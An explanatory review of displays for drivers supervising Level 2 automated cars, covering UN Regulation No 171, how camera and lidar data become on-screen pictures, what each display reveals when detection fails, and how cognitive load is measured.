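# Displays for drivers who supervise automated driving: annotated views, raw sensor data and cognitive load

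## What a supervising driver has to do, and what a display can show

In supervised automated driving, the car steers, accelerates and brakes while a person in the driver's seat watches the road and intervenes when the car is about to make a mistake, without waiting for a request. Many of these cars have a screen that shows some of what the sensors and software have detected, such as other vehicles, lane lines or people crossing. Engineers and psychologists study how much this display helps the driver supervise and how much attention it takes.

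Suppose such a car is holding its lane on a motorway at dusk, at 110 km/h, and its software does not register a wooden pallet lying in the lane 150 metres ahead. The car keeps its speed and gives no warning. The driver has just under five seconds to see the pallet, realise that the car is not going to brake for it, and brake or steer. The example is invented, but the rules for approving these cars do not rule it out. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) standard for such systems, acknowledges in its introduction that a system may be unable to recognise certain environmental conditions, and relies on the driver to be in control at all times.

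Software cannot highlight a pallet it has missed, but a display might still let the driver see that the car has missed it. That possibility is behind much of the interest in showing people the car's perception. In *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load*, Colley, Eder and colleagues (2021) argue that people can see when the car is uncertain if they can watch it mislabel an object or switch rapidly between labels.

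### Who watches the road

SAE International, an engineering association, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5 in its standard J3016. Supervised automated driving is Level 2, where the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road throughout. At Level 3 the system watches the road, but a human must stay available to take over when prompted. At Level 4 the car needs no human supervision in the conditions its maker designed it for.

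Level 2 and Level 3 also differ legally. UNECE lets drivers disengage from the driving task only at Level 3 and above; at Level 2 the driver keeps full responsibility. The UN adopted international rules for the higher levels on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). According to Mondaq's legal summary, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, those rules start at Level 3, so they do not cover the Level 2 driver approaching the pallet.

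Researchers have tried displays on people in four roles, and the role changes what the display is for:

- A supervising driver (Level 2) watches the road all the time and glances at the display in between.
- A fallback driver (Level 3) may be reading or watching a film when the car requests a takeover, and then has to catch up with the traffic quickly.
- A passenger (Level 4) has nothing to do, and looks at the display out of curiosity or for reassurance.
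- A remote assistant sits at a workstation away from the car and helps a driverless vehicle that cannot work out how to proceed. This person has no windscreen, so looking at the display takes nothing away from watching the road.

Findings carry over only partly between these roles. Colley and colleagues tested whether it helps to colour the objects that the car has detected, which is close to what we would like to know about supervising drivers. But the 32 people in their first experiment took part online, as passengers. They watched five videos of a simulated city ride, each about 50 seconds long, and were told to follow the car's detections closely and then assess them. A supervising driver who did that would be neglecting the road. The researchers also left out any marking of urgency because their passengers were not supposed to intervene, yet urgency may be what a supervising driver most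 needs to see. They hoped that people who felt well informed about the situation would be less inclined to take control, so that the automation could continue driving. But being well informed helps the driver approaching the pallet only if it leads to a takeover.

Some results should generalize across roles better than others. A person's role probably has little effect on whether they can tell a cyclist from a lamp post on a given display without training. It probably has a good deal of effect on the effort the display requires, the trust it creates and the speed of the person's reaction, because these depend on what else the person has to do at the time.

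### Situation awareness, trust and load

Situation awareness has three levels: perceiving what is around, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. On the motorway, the driver must see the pallet, understand that it is in the car's own lane and that the car is not slowing, and anticipate the collision. UNECE asks drivers to monitor the system's performance as well as the surroundings, so a supervising driver needs situation awareness of both at once. A driver who sees the pallet can still lose two seconds by assuming that the car has detected it too.

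Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. A driver can be right to rely on the car while it follows a lorry and wrong to rely on it thirty seconds later when a pallet lies in the road, so more trust is not always better. UNECE treats overreliance as a safety risk that grows as the system improves, because drivers trust a better system more and supervise it less, to the point of mistaking it for full automation. In a study by Colley and colleagues, passengers gave higher trust ratings when coloured marks lay directly on both moving objects and signposts than when a tablet showed the marks (a mean of 5.17, against 4.59 and 4.65 for the two tablet versions). These ratings measure how much passengers trusted the car, and showing that their trust was calibrated would require comparing it with how often the car was right.

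Cognitive load, also called mental workload, is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task uses. Researchers usually estimate it from questionnaires, performance on a second task or bodily signals. Driver assistance should lower it, and UNECE lists reduced workload among the purposes of these systems. Reading a display uses some of the capacity that automation frees, which the driver also needs for noticing obstacles such as pallets.

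### The kinds of display

The displays differ in how much the software selects and interprets before the driver sees anything. Raw sensor displays involve the least processing and show either a point cloud or an object list. A point cloud is the set of 3D points that a lidar (a laser scanner) or a radar measures on surrounding surfaces. An object list, which lists what the software has detected, is already processed but not prepared for lay readers. Pictures made for people involve more selection and interpretation. The table shows what each display might contain in the motorway scene, for a lorry that the software has detected and for the pallet that it has missed.

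| Display | The lorry, detected | The pallet, missed |
|---|---|---|
| Point cloud | A box-shaped cluster of dots | Perhaps a low clump of dots, if the sensor caught it |
| Object list | A row: truck, 60 m ahead, 88 km/h, confidence 0.97 | No row |
| Annotated camera view (live video with marks drawn on it) | The filmed lorry with a box around it | The filmed pallet without a box |
| Rendered scene (a computer-drawn model built from the object list) | A drawn lorry on a drawn road | Empty road |
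| Augmented-reality display (marks on or next to the real objects, seen through the windscreen) | The real lorry with an outline | The real pallet without an outline |
| Risk annotation (a mark for what the software rates dangerous, added to any of the pictures) | A red outline if the lorry brakes hard | No mark |

The rendered scene is the tidiest of these displays but helps least when detection fails, because the drawing leaves out any object that the car hasn't listed. The driver can discover the error only by comparing the drawing with the road. A camera view or a windscreen display makes the comparison easier by showing the unmarked pallet beside the marked lorry, provided that the driver knows what a missing mark means. Colley and colleagues assume that viewers will take an unmarked object for an undetected one. Yet in two of their versions they coloured only moving objects and deliberately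 left signposts plain, and nothing on the screen shows whether the car missed an unmarked object or the designer chose not to mark it.

These pictures can appear on the instrument panel behind the steering wheel, on a screen in the centre of the dashboard, or in the windscreen. The experiment used a tablet in the centre, following the layout of Tesla and Mercedes cars. A head-up display projects a small image into the driver's view of the road; Colley and colleagues cite one from Volkswagen with a virtual screen of 217 by 88 millimetres. Marks that stay on every object need a display across the whole windscreen. The researchers simulated such a display and described it as the eventual goal.

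### Eyes on the display, eyes on the road

Designers intend the display to help the driver watch the road, but the driver has to look away from the road to read it. At 110 km/h, the car travels about 30 metres during a one-second glance at the centre screen. The driver then has to find what the screen showed in the real scene. Colley and colleagues saw signs of this second difficulty even among passengers who did not have to watch the road. When they added signposts to the set of coloured objects, the average usability score (out of 100) fell slightly on the tablet, from 64.1 to 62.7, but rose from 73.8 to 77.7 when the marks lay on the objects themselves. They attributed the difference to the work of matching more objects on the tablet with the world outside. Participants also rated the tablet as more demanding overall.

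Moving the marks to the windscreen means the driver no longer has to glance down, but the marks can still draw attention from the road, since a driver looking straight ahead can be reading an outline. Colley and colleagues cite earlier researchers' warning that head-up displays can clutter the view and distract the driver.

### What UN Regulation No. 171 demands

Regulation No. 171 governs the approval of "driver control assistance systems", UNECE's name for Level 2 systems of this kind. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, 61 contracting parties were applying it at the time of a recent vote. The United States, Canada and China are not parties to the 1958 agreement it is based on, according to Mondaq.

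The driver's duty in the 2024 text is plain: drivers always remain responsible for control of the vehicle and must permanently monitor the surroundings and the system. Strictly, though, UNECE describes this duty without imposing it. The introduction makes clear that the regulation sets no requirements for drivers, so the enforceable obligation has to come from national traffic law. The regulation binds manufacturers, whose system must inform or warn the driver about

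- its status, active or on stand-by;
- a manoeuvre in progress;
- any specific action that the driver needs to take;
- a system boundary (a limit of the conditions that the system can handle) that it has detected and reached;
- a boundary that it has detected ahead;
- failures that it has detected;
- manoeuvres that it intends to carry out, whether the driver confirms them or the system starts them.

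The system must also continuously display the speed limit it has determined. Its messages must be unambiguous and timely, with the urgent ones first. UNECE asks in general terms for enough information to let the driver supervise, but the itemised duties do not include showing objects on the road, so a manufacturer can meet them with symbols and text and never show a detected vehicle. The items on boundaries and failures cover only what the system itself has detected, so a pallet it does not recognise need not trigger any of them.

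Under the 2024 text, a driver who studies a rendered scene on the dashboard or instrument panel counts as visually disengaged. A camera has to follow the driver's gaze, and the driver is disengaged when looking away from every area relevant to driving. Manufacturers define those areas but cannot include the dashboard or the instrument panel. Above 10 km/h, the system must ask the driver to look back at the road after at most five seconds of disengagement, intensify the request within three more seconds, and tell the driver to take direct control within another five. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 150 metres in the first five seconds, the whole distance to the pallet. Manufacturers can make the system warn sooner. A 200-millisecond glance back at the road can be enough for the driver to count as re-engaged, but manufacturers must also have a strategy for drivers who repeatedly look away.

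A windscreen display fits this rule more easily because the driver reads it while facing the road. But the camera registers only where the driver's eyes point, so it may not distinguish a driver absorbed in the display's marks from one watching the traffic. UNECE acknowledges that current monitoring cannot directly assess cognitive disengagement.

The regulation is changing quickly. The original text entered into force on 22 September 2024, and GlobalAutoRegs lists a first supplement to it as in force from 12 June 2025. A larger revision, the 01 series of amendments, became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025). According to GlobalAutoRegs (2024), it allows manoeuvres that the system starts by itself and driving without requests to keep hands on the wheel. UNECE's experts have continued to draft separate supplements for the original text and the 01 series, so the rules for a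 given car depend on the version it was approved under.

A 02 series followed in June 2026, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. If it has the same six-month notice period as the 01 series, it cannot bind anyone before late December 2026. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, objected to the draft. According to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door to risky "Level 2++" technology* (2026), the new rules let a car overtake without the driver's confirmation, with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways and on the wheel on every type of road. The session minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* record that Norway's representative welcomed the stronger provisions on driver monitoring but feared that the extensions bring these systems too close to automated driving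 proper. China's representative asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each series adds new uses and does not repair safety defects in the one before, and the chair of the working party said it would welcome safety data from any delegation.

These changes make where the driver looks more important. In the 2024 text, the system checks both the driver's hands and gaze. If a car no longer has to request hands on the wheel, it checks the driver mainly by gaze. If a car starts its own overtaking manoeuvres, the driver also has to learn about them from a display in time to object.

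## How sensor data become a picture on the screen

Everything a driver sees on the display has passed through several stages of software. The sensors measure light or radio waves. In the classic modular design, software then detects objects in the measurements, classifies them, tracks them over time, lists them, predicts where they will go and draws some of them on a screen. Each stage loses some information and can introduce errors, so it matters which stage a display takes its data from.

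In another invented scene, a supervised car with a camera and a lidar is driving through a town at 50 km/h when a pedestrian, 0.5 metres wide and 1.7 metres tall, steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead. At that speed the car would reach the pedestrian in 2.9 seconds.

### What the sensors measure

A camera records brightness and colour on a grid of pixels. If a row of 2,500 pixels covers a 100-degree view evenly, the pedestrian fills about 18 pixels by 61, or roughly 1,100 in all. That is usually enough for a viewer to recognise a human figure. Distance is harder to judge, because a child close by and an adult farther away can fill the same part of the picture. According to a copy of a BMW 8 Series manual on ManualsHive, the front and rear camera pictures are distorted in places and unsuitable for estimating distances.

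A lidar measures distance directly. It sends out laser pulses, times the echoes and turns each echo into one point in space. Suppose that neighbouring pulses are 0.2° apart horizontally and 0.4° apart vertically. Seen from 40 metres, the pedestrian is 0.72° wide and 2.43° tall, which gives

points ≈ (0.72 ÷ 0.2) × (2.43 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 3.6 columns × 6.1 rows ≈ 22.

A pedestrian's angular width and height both halve when the distance doubles, so at 80 metres only about 5 points fall on the pedestrian. Even at 40 metres the rows of points are 28 centimetres apart, so at most one row hits the pedestrian's head.

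These counts assume that every pulse returns to the sensor. For *Quality Evaluation for Colored Point Clouds Produced by Autonomous Vehicle Sensor Fusion* (2025), engineers at Michigan Technological University and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology built a test object with two contrasting sides. One was white, rough and concave, so that it sent light back to the sensor, and the other was black, smooth and convex, so that it absorbed the light or deflected it elsewhere. A pedestrian in a dark, glossy raincoat is closer to the black side. The engineers tested the object in a laboratory, at most five metres from the sensors, so we cannot use their results to estimate how many of the 22 points would be lost with a raincoat.

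Some supervised cars have no lidar. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the Model 3 manual, describes a system that models the surroundings using cameras. In such a car, the software estimates the 40-metre distance to the pedestrian, and if the display shows the pedestrian at the wrong distance, the error may come from that estimate.

### Lining up camera and lidar

To draw a lidar-measured box on a video picture, the software needs each sensor's exact position and orientation. An alignment error of one degree shifts the box by 70 centimetres at 40 metres, which is more than the width of a pedestrian. The box then appears beside the person, and the driver may take it for a second object. Wögerbauer, Bernhard and Hecht (2024), in *Synthetic Displays and Their Potential for Driver Assistance Systems*, warn of double images when designers overlay pictures from different sensors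 without common reference points.

Cameras and lidars sample at different rates, so their data must also be matched in time. *Research on Unmanned Driving Interface Based on Lidar Imaging Technology* (2022) describes a system that collects both streams at the same fixed interval and pairs the results. Its lidar swept 190 degrees, but to save computing time the system deleted every laser point outside the camera's field of view. It then searched the image only where the lidar had indicated an obstacle. This was enough to find a traffic cone straight ahead. But someone approaching from the side, outside the camera's view, would be removed from the data before detection began, so no display that relied on those data could show them.

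Even a point cloud may be processed before it reaches the screen. One program in the Michigan test only coloured the measured points, while another also inserted new points between the lidar's rows. The added points make the pedestrian's six rows look more like a body, which probably helps a lay viewer, but many of the points on the screen are then guesses, and the viewer cannot tell which.

### From points to a list of objects

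Detection groups pixels or points and registers that something is there. Classification gives it a name from a list that the developers drew up. Neural networks often do both at once and return a box with a class and a confidence value. After tracking has added a speed, the pedestrian's row in the object list might look like this:

| Class | Ahead | To the right | Speed | Direction | Size | Confidence |
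|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 40 m | 2.5 m | 1.4 m/s | Towards the lane | 0.5 × 1.7 m | 0.86 |

The row adds a name and a position that the pixels did not contain, but it omits which way the pedestrian is looking and whether they are holding a phone or a child's hand. Waabi, a company that develops self-driving software, says that object-based methods in general lose such information, treating everything as boxes without fine detail.

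The confidence value helps decide whether the pedestrian gets a row at all. The Nanjing researchers combined their sensors with Bayes' rule, which in this case reads

P(pedestrian | camera, lidar) ∝ P(pedestrian) × P(camera result | pedestrian) × P(lidar result | pedestrian).

Suppose the software starts out undecided. The camera result is four times as likely if this is a pedestrian as if it is not, and the lidar result is 1.5 times as likely. Multiplying the two gives odds of 6 to 1, or a confidence of 0.86. If a low sun then washes out the video, the camera result may count against a pedestrian, with a ratio of 0.43. The odds fall to 0.64 to 1 and the confidence to 0.39. If the software lists only objects above 0.5, the row disappears, although the lidar is still measuring all 22 points. A lower threshold would keep the pedestrian but would also list more shadows and signposts as people.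 The calculation also assumes that the sensors err independently, but heavy rain can degrade both.

*DIO: Decomposable Implicit 4D Occupancy Flow World Model* (Diehl, 2025) points out that a predefined set of classes can make a system less robust to new or unusual objects. A pedestrian carrying a mattress might be one. The alternative is to predict occupancy, meaning which parts of the surrounding space are filled now and which will be filled in the next few seconds, without having to identify what fills them. Waabi's earlier occupancy model learned this from lidar data without human labels and captured finer shapes than boxes do. But it treated the whole scene as a single entity, so the software could not reason about how separate road users interact. DIO is the company's attempt to combine occupancy prediction with that kind of reasoning. A display built on occupancy could show an unidentified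 shape where an object list has no entry, which would have been useful to the driver approaching the pallet.

### Tracking, prediction and delay

Tracking links the detections from one moment to the next, which is how systems estimate speed from cameras and most lidars. A common method, the Kalman filter, predicts where the pedestrian should be by now and takes a weighted average of the prediction and the new measurement. The Nanjing researchers note that it needs little storage and gives the statistically best estimate if the model of the motion is right and the measurement errors follow a normal distribution. If the pedestrian stops suddenly, the model is wrong, and the list briefly shows them as still walking. Trackers can also swap two people whose paths cross, or keep someone in the list after they have gone. Developers choose how many missed detections a tracker allows before it removes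 an object from the list. A higher limit makes the picture steadier but leaves more objects on the screen that are no longer there.

Prediction extends the track into the future. At 1.4 m/s, the pedestrian walks about 4 metres in the 2.9 seconds before the car arrives, more than the 2.5 metres to the car's path. If the row showed a speed of zero instead, the pedestrian would appear to be waiting at the kerb. Risk annotations are based on predictions like this one, so a small error in speed can change whether the pedestrian gets a warning colour.

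These steps take time. If, for illustration, a lidar sweep takes 100 milliseconds, detection 50, confirmation by two further sweeps 200 and drawing 50, the total is 0.4 seconds, in which the car travels 5.6 metres. By the time the drawn pedestrian appears, the real one is about 34 metres away, and a driver looking through the windscreen could have seen them without that delay. The driving software does not have to wait for the drawing either, so the car may already be braking. Wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025), which translates a post by Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, reports that one such computation, reconstructing the surroundings in 3D from the cameras, takes about 220 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 3 metres in that time.

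### Drawing the pedestrian

For an annotated camera view, the software draws a box on the video where the object's listed position falls. The rest of the video stays visible, whether or not it is useful. Placing marks on the windscreen also requires measuring the position of the driver's head, because a mark that covers a pedestrian from one seat position misses them from another.

A rendered scene starts from an empty road. For an object classed as a pedestrian, the software places a stock figure at the listed position. The figure's clothes and legs don't come from the sensor data. *Tesla FSD Beta 10.12 will receive more detailed vehicle models*, an article about an early test version on the enthusiast site Not Tesla App, describes Tesla's models of other cars as purposely vague so that they can stand for any vehicle. According to the same site's guide, *All Tesla FSD Visualizations and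 What They Mean*, the car drew orange cones for traffic cones, construction barrels and sometimes mailboxes.

A stock figure based on 5 sensor points at 80 metres looks as solid as one based on 22 points at 40 metres, unless the designer adds a mark for uncertainty. The point cloud is harder to read, but it shows this difference.

Designers can also depart from the real scene on purpose. Wögerbauer and colleagues distinguish views through glass or mirrors, video, and synthetic displays that software builds from sensor data. Designers can add marks to any of these, but removing an object from video takes extra processing, while a synthetic display can just leave it out. Wögerbauer and colleagues suggest deleting a tree that hides a pedestrian. In earlier work, they enlarged the image of accelerating cars in a simulated replacement for the rear-view mirror to correct the errors people make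 when judging such cars. These edits create a problem for supervising drivers, because a difference between the screen and the street might reveal a detection error, and the designer has now added differences on purpose.

### What each display shows when the software fails

How much a display gives away depends on where the chain broke. The table follows the pedestrian at 40 metres through four cases.

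| What happens | Point cloud | Object list | Annotated camera view | Rendered scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector misses the pedestrian | About 22 dots | No row | The filmed pedestrian, no box | Empty road |
| The software takes the pedestrian for a post | About 22 dots | A row for a post | The filmed pedestrian in a box labelled "post" | A drawn post |
| A dark coat returns no laser light, but the camera software works | No dots | A row with a less certain distance | The filmed pedestrian in a box | A drawn pedestrian, perhaps misplaced |
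| The software detects the pedestrian, but the designer leaves pedestrians unmarked | About 22 dots | A row | The filmed pedestrian, no box | Empty road |

In the first case, the displays differ as they did for the missed pallet. The point cloud helps only someone who can recognise a person in 22 dots, and the driver would have to check the object list against the street row by row. On the camera view and the rendered scene, this case looks identical to the last one, an ambiguity that also affected the signposts Colley and colleagues left plain. Waiting for a box to appear is also dangerous, because the car travels 14 of the 40 metres if the driver gives it one second to draw the box.

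Basantis (2019), in *Assessing Alternate Approaches for Conveying Automated Vehicle “Intentions”*, staged this kind of failure on a closed test track at Virginia Tech. Volunteers rode as passengers in an automated car while a dummy pedestrian crossed its path, presented as detected in one version and undetected in another. The pedestrian cues on the display depended on the car entering a marked zone of the track, so the experimenters controlled what the passengers were told. Basantis concludes that such displays should represent the surroundings consistently and accurately. This is sensible advice for passengers' trust, but the volunteers were not supervising the car, and the study mainly measured their ratings of comfort, safety, trust and awareness.

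### When the car drives without an object list

When the object list feeds both the screen and the driving software, an empty spot on the screen is a fairly good sign that the software has no object there either. In some newer cars, an end-to-end network turns sensor data into steering and acceleration without an object list in between. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that the resulting decisions are hard to interpret.

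In the 2025 conference talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, says that the network driving the car "no longer is doing explicit perception" of vehicles or road boundaries. It reduces about two billion pieces of input, covering some 30 seconds of driving, to the next steering command and the next acceleration. Tesla's developers train the whole network together. In a post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy writes that "the gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs", which means that training can use an error in the final command to correct every stage before it.

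Besides driving commands, the same network can also output detected objects, traffic lights and road boundaries. *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026) describes these extra outputs as a way to debug and understand the system. The 2025 talk does not specify which output Tesla draws on the driver's screen. If the picture comes from the extra outputs, as seems likely, then the picture and the braking depend on partly different computations.

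According to Tesla's manual, the picture on the screen may not be a "holistic representation" of what the system takes into account, and may leave out camera data that the system uses. So the car can respond to something the screen doesn't show. Two of Elluswamy's clips may be examples. In one, the car crosses into an empty oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. In the other, it brakes for a car that is skidding away from its path, before that car hits a barrier and bounces back. He presents both as successes, but a driver watching a rendered scene might see no reason for the swerve or the hard braking.

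The manual does not cover the opposite case, where the screen shows the pedestrian but the car fails to respond. This can happen in a modular car if the planning software makes a mistake. It could also happen in an end-to-end car if one part of the network has correctly detected the pedestrian but the part that controls the brakes does not use that result.

The picture on the screen and the driving command share sensors and much of the network, and Elluswamy argues that the extra outputs help the network produce the right command. He also says engineers can trace a wrong action back to what the network failed to understand, which would be pointless if the picture and the command were unrelated. But in his 2025 talk he doesn't say how often they disagree, and he calls the control actions the only output that actually matters in the car. Until someone publishes that rate, a driver of an end-to-end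 car has reason to be suspicious when a figure is missing from the screen, but a drawn figure is only weak evidence that the car will brake.

### What production cars show

Tesla's Model 3 shows a rendered scene of the road, vehicles, pedestrians, kerbs and bicycles on its central touchscreen. The display highlights some objects, which Tesla says are the ones the system is "actively controlling for". Blue arrows appear in the lane when the car slows for traffic ahead. The driver can enlarge the scene to fill the screen. In the Model S, an earlier edition of *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* puts a similar scene on the instrument panel behind the steering wheel. The manuals for both cars require constant attention to the road, and under the UN rules on driver monitoring neither the touchscreen nor the instrument panel would count as an area relevant to driving.

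The highlights may be the most useful part for a supervisor, because they concern the car's response as well as its detections. A pedestrian shown without a highlight might be someone the car has detected but is not responding to. However, the manual gives no procedure for using the highlights this way, and it tells drivers never to predict where the car will stop or continue.

BMW displays its rendered scene on the instrument panel. In the iX handbook, BMW (2023) describes an animation that accompanies the assistance functions, in which the drawn car changes lanes when the real car does, and notes that the view takes only detected objects into account. In the X3 M handbook, BMW (2021) warns more bluntly that the system "may indicate something wrong". These statements cover both missed and misclassified pedestrians, but a driver who has not read the handbook has no reason to suspect either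 error from a clean drawing.

BMW has also sold a display that is closer to a raw sensor view. Its Night Vision option, advertised for the X5, shows the picture from an infrared camera on the control screen and warns of people and larger animals on a possible collision course. If the warning software misses a person, that person can still be visible in the thermal picture. BMW Group's *With the launch of the Neue Klasse* (2026) describes a much more selective display for the company's newest cars, a warning function that shows recognised traffic signs in the driver's field of view.

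### Lidar views for robotaxi passengers

None of these displays shows the driver a point cloud, but some robotaxi passengers did see one. Alexander, a designer who worked for a robotaxi company, describes replacing a passenger screen that looked like an engineering tool. The upper part of the new screen showed a panoramic video with cars marked in blue and pedestrians and cyclists in yellowish green, and the lower part showed a view constructed from the lidar data. Passengers could switch between several viewpoints or tap to look behind the car.

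Combining the two views avoids some of the weaknesses in the table. The video makes a missed pedestrian easy to recognise, and the lidar view might show whether the sensor had measured anything at that spot. Alexander, however, wanted to reassure passengers that the car had detected the person stepping out or the big truck in front, in a friendly way that was neither too simple nor too technical. He refined the design on rides with passengers in Texas and test users in California, and reports that 98% of riders said they felt safe. He hopes that the screen contributed to this, but it is impossible to know without a group that rode with a different screen. The passengers also had time to compare the two views, which a driver with 2.9 seconds left does not.

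## What makes a display mentally demanding, and how that is measured

A driver who checks the display for a pedestrian 40 metres ahead has to find the pedestrian among everything else on the screen, decode the symbol, match it to a person on the street, judge whether that person could affect the car's driving, and then look back at the road. The traffic has changed in the meantime, so the driver also has to pick up the scene again. Cognitive load depends on how many of these steps the display leaves to the driver and how hard it makes each one.

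| Display | Find | Decode | Match to the road | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point cloud | Search the whole cloud | Recognise a shape in a few dots | Translate from another viewpoint | Left to the driver |
| Object list | Read row by row | Easy words, harder numbers | Turn metres into a place on the street | Work it out from speed and distance |
| Annotated camera view | Marks guide the eye | Learn what the marks mean | Compare video and windscreen | Left to the driver |
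| Rendered scene | Little clutter | Simple figures | Compare drawing and windscreen | Left to the driver |
| Augmented-reality display | Marks guide the eye | Learn what the marks mean | Saved, if the mark lands on the object | Left to the driver |
| Risk annotation | One or two marks stand out | Learn the warning colour | Depends on the picture underneath | Done by the software |

These entries follow from how the displays are built, and only experiments can show how much effort each one takes. Whenever a display saves the driver an operation, the software does it instead. A supervising driver may have to repeat that work before relying on it, such as the judgement behind a red outline.

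People can misread even simple symbols. For *Transparency Assessment of Automated Vehicle Human-Machine Interface*, Liu (2024) showed pictures of BMW, Tesla and Volkswagen displays for supervised driving to 33 people online and asked which icons they used to tell what the car was doing. The Volkswagen display included a small car icon that appeared whether or not the system had detected a vehicle ahead, but some participants thought it meant that one had been detected.

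### Reading a list of twelve objects

Suppose the object list has 12 rows and the driver needs 0.3 seconds to read each one. Reading the whole list takes

12 × 0.3 s = 3.6 s,

while reading a single highlighted object takes perhaps 0.5 seconds. At 50 km/h, the car travels 50 metres in 3.6 seconds and 7 metres in half a second. The pedestrian is 40 metres away, so the car would get there before the driver had finished the list.

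If the pedestrian is equally likely to be in any row, the driver finds the right row after about two seconds on average. But a supervising driver also needs to know when the pedestrian is not in the list, which requires reading all 12 rows. Sorting the rows by distance would shorten the search, but the rows would change order as the traffic moved. The highlight is much faster, but only for objects that the software has detected.

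The scan takes 2.4 seconds at 0.2 seconds a row and 6 seconds at 0.5, but both reading times are assumptions. The closest thing here to a measurement is from Liu, who timed how long the online participants needed before they felt that they understood a display. Liu's results can't replace either assumption, because the pictures showed ordinary instrument displays without a table of objects and the results combine the times with the correctness of the answers.

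### Crowded scenes

Objects are also harder to find when there is more around them. In a brief glance, the visual system can separate only a few objects from their surroundings, usually large, high-contrast ones. Interference from nearby objects, which psychologists call visual crowding, is strongest away from where the eyes are looking. Someone looking for pedestrians can therefore miss one beside three parked cars. Cyclists and motorcyclists are also easy to miss in dense traffic, although they stand out better on an empty road.

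People who glimpse a crowded street are more likely to miss a pedestrian who is there than to report one who isn't. They rarely miss one if something has already drawn their eyes to the right place and they have time to look. This is a good reason to mark pedestrians and cyclists but not everything else, since ten bright boxes around parked cars would compete with the pedestrian for the driver's attention. A crowded rendered scene probably has the same problem on a smaller scale, because the driver reads it in short glances too.

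### Asking people how hard it was

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a questionnaire with six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. People fill it in after a task, and researchers often average the six answers into one score from 0 to 100. It is cheap and works in any kind of vehicle, but the average can hide the effect of a display. If a new display raises mental demand by 12 points and leaves the other five scales unchanged, the average rises by only 2.

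The Driving Activity Load Index (DALI) adapts this questionnaire to driving, with scales such as attention and visual demand. *You Shall Not Pass* (Bauske and Fleig, 2025) used it to compare two head-up displays that warned against unsafe overtaking on country roads. One showed only a warning icon, and the other added the distance to the next place where overtaking might be possible. The 19 people in the analysis drove manually in a virtual-reality simulator rather than supervising automation.

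The overall DALI score did not differ significantly among the icon, the detailed display and driving with neither. On the attention scale, however, the icon scored lower than the detailed display (p = 0.04). It also tended to score lower than no display (p = 0.09), perhaps because drivers could stop looking for a chance to overtake while the warning was on, which is roughly how one participant described it. These are modest results from a small group and several comparisons, but participants also rated the icon as less distracting (p = 0.008). They complained most about the distance figures, which changed every second.

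Questionnaires also rely on memory. Liu describes an on-road study by Heikoop and colleagues in which drivers left the motorway and parked before they rated their workload. By then, a few demanding seconds may have blurred into an easy half hour. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, instead paused a simulated drive at traffic lights and stop signs and asked 16 people for a single workload rating. They filled the gaps between ratings with the model

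W(k + 1) = aW(k) + bd(k) + c,

where W is workload, k counts the seconds, and d is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. The constants a, b and c differ from person to person. If a were 0.95, for example, half of the extra load from a construction zone would still be there about 14 seconds after leaving it. This gives a value for every second, but the values between stops are estimates, and people gave all their ratings while the car was standing still.

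### Measuring load during the drive

A detection-response task measures the driver's spare mental capacity. In the standard version, a small light or a vibration appears every three to five seconds, and the driver presses a button attached to a finger. Slow or missing responses suggest that the main task is using more capacity. Liu cites a simulator study by Cantin and colleagues, based on the same principle, in which people driving manually reacted more slowly to a sound at intersections than on simpler stretches of road. In supervised driving, the task gives a bored driver something to do, which may change the state that researchers want to study.

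Eye trackers record where the driver looks, for how long and how often, without adding a task. They are the most direct way to measure how much a display draws the driver's gaze from the road. But like the cameras that UNECE requires, they cannot show whether the driver is thinking about what is in view. They can also record pupil size, which increases slightly with mental effort but reacts much more strongly to light, so a tunnel, low sun or a bright display can mask the effect.

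Heart measures use the intervals between beats. Under mental load the heart tends to beat faster and more evenly. A common measure of this evenness is the root mean square of successive differences (RMSSD). For four intervals of 800, 840, 810 and 850 milliseconds, the differences are 40, −30 and 40, so

RMSSD = √((40² + 30² + 40²) ÷ 3) ≈ 37 ms.

Lower heart rate variability suggests higher load. Skin sensors measure how well the skin conducts a weak current, which rises with sweating. The rise starts about two to five seconds after its cause, so it may be impossible to tell which of two quick glances was demanding. Heart and skin measures also respond to stress and surprise, so a startled driver may produce readings similar to those of a driver struggling with the display.

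Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Higher load usually goes with weaker alpha waves (8–12 Hz) and stronger theta waves (4–7 Hz). EEG follows changes within fractions of a second, but it also picks up brain activity unrelated to the display, such as that from steering and watching traffic. Liu suggests analysing only the brain's response just after the driver's eyes reach the display, which would help to separate reading from driving.

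### How sensitive the measures were in Liu's experiments

Liu tested several of these measures on the same three displays in a driving simulator. The clear display had large, high-contrast icons and showed a message if the automated steering failed to start. The poor display had small, faint icons and silently went into standby if the steering failed to start, so the driver had to notice that the car was not steering. The third display combined the clear icons with the silent standby.

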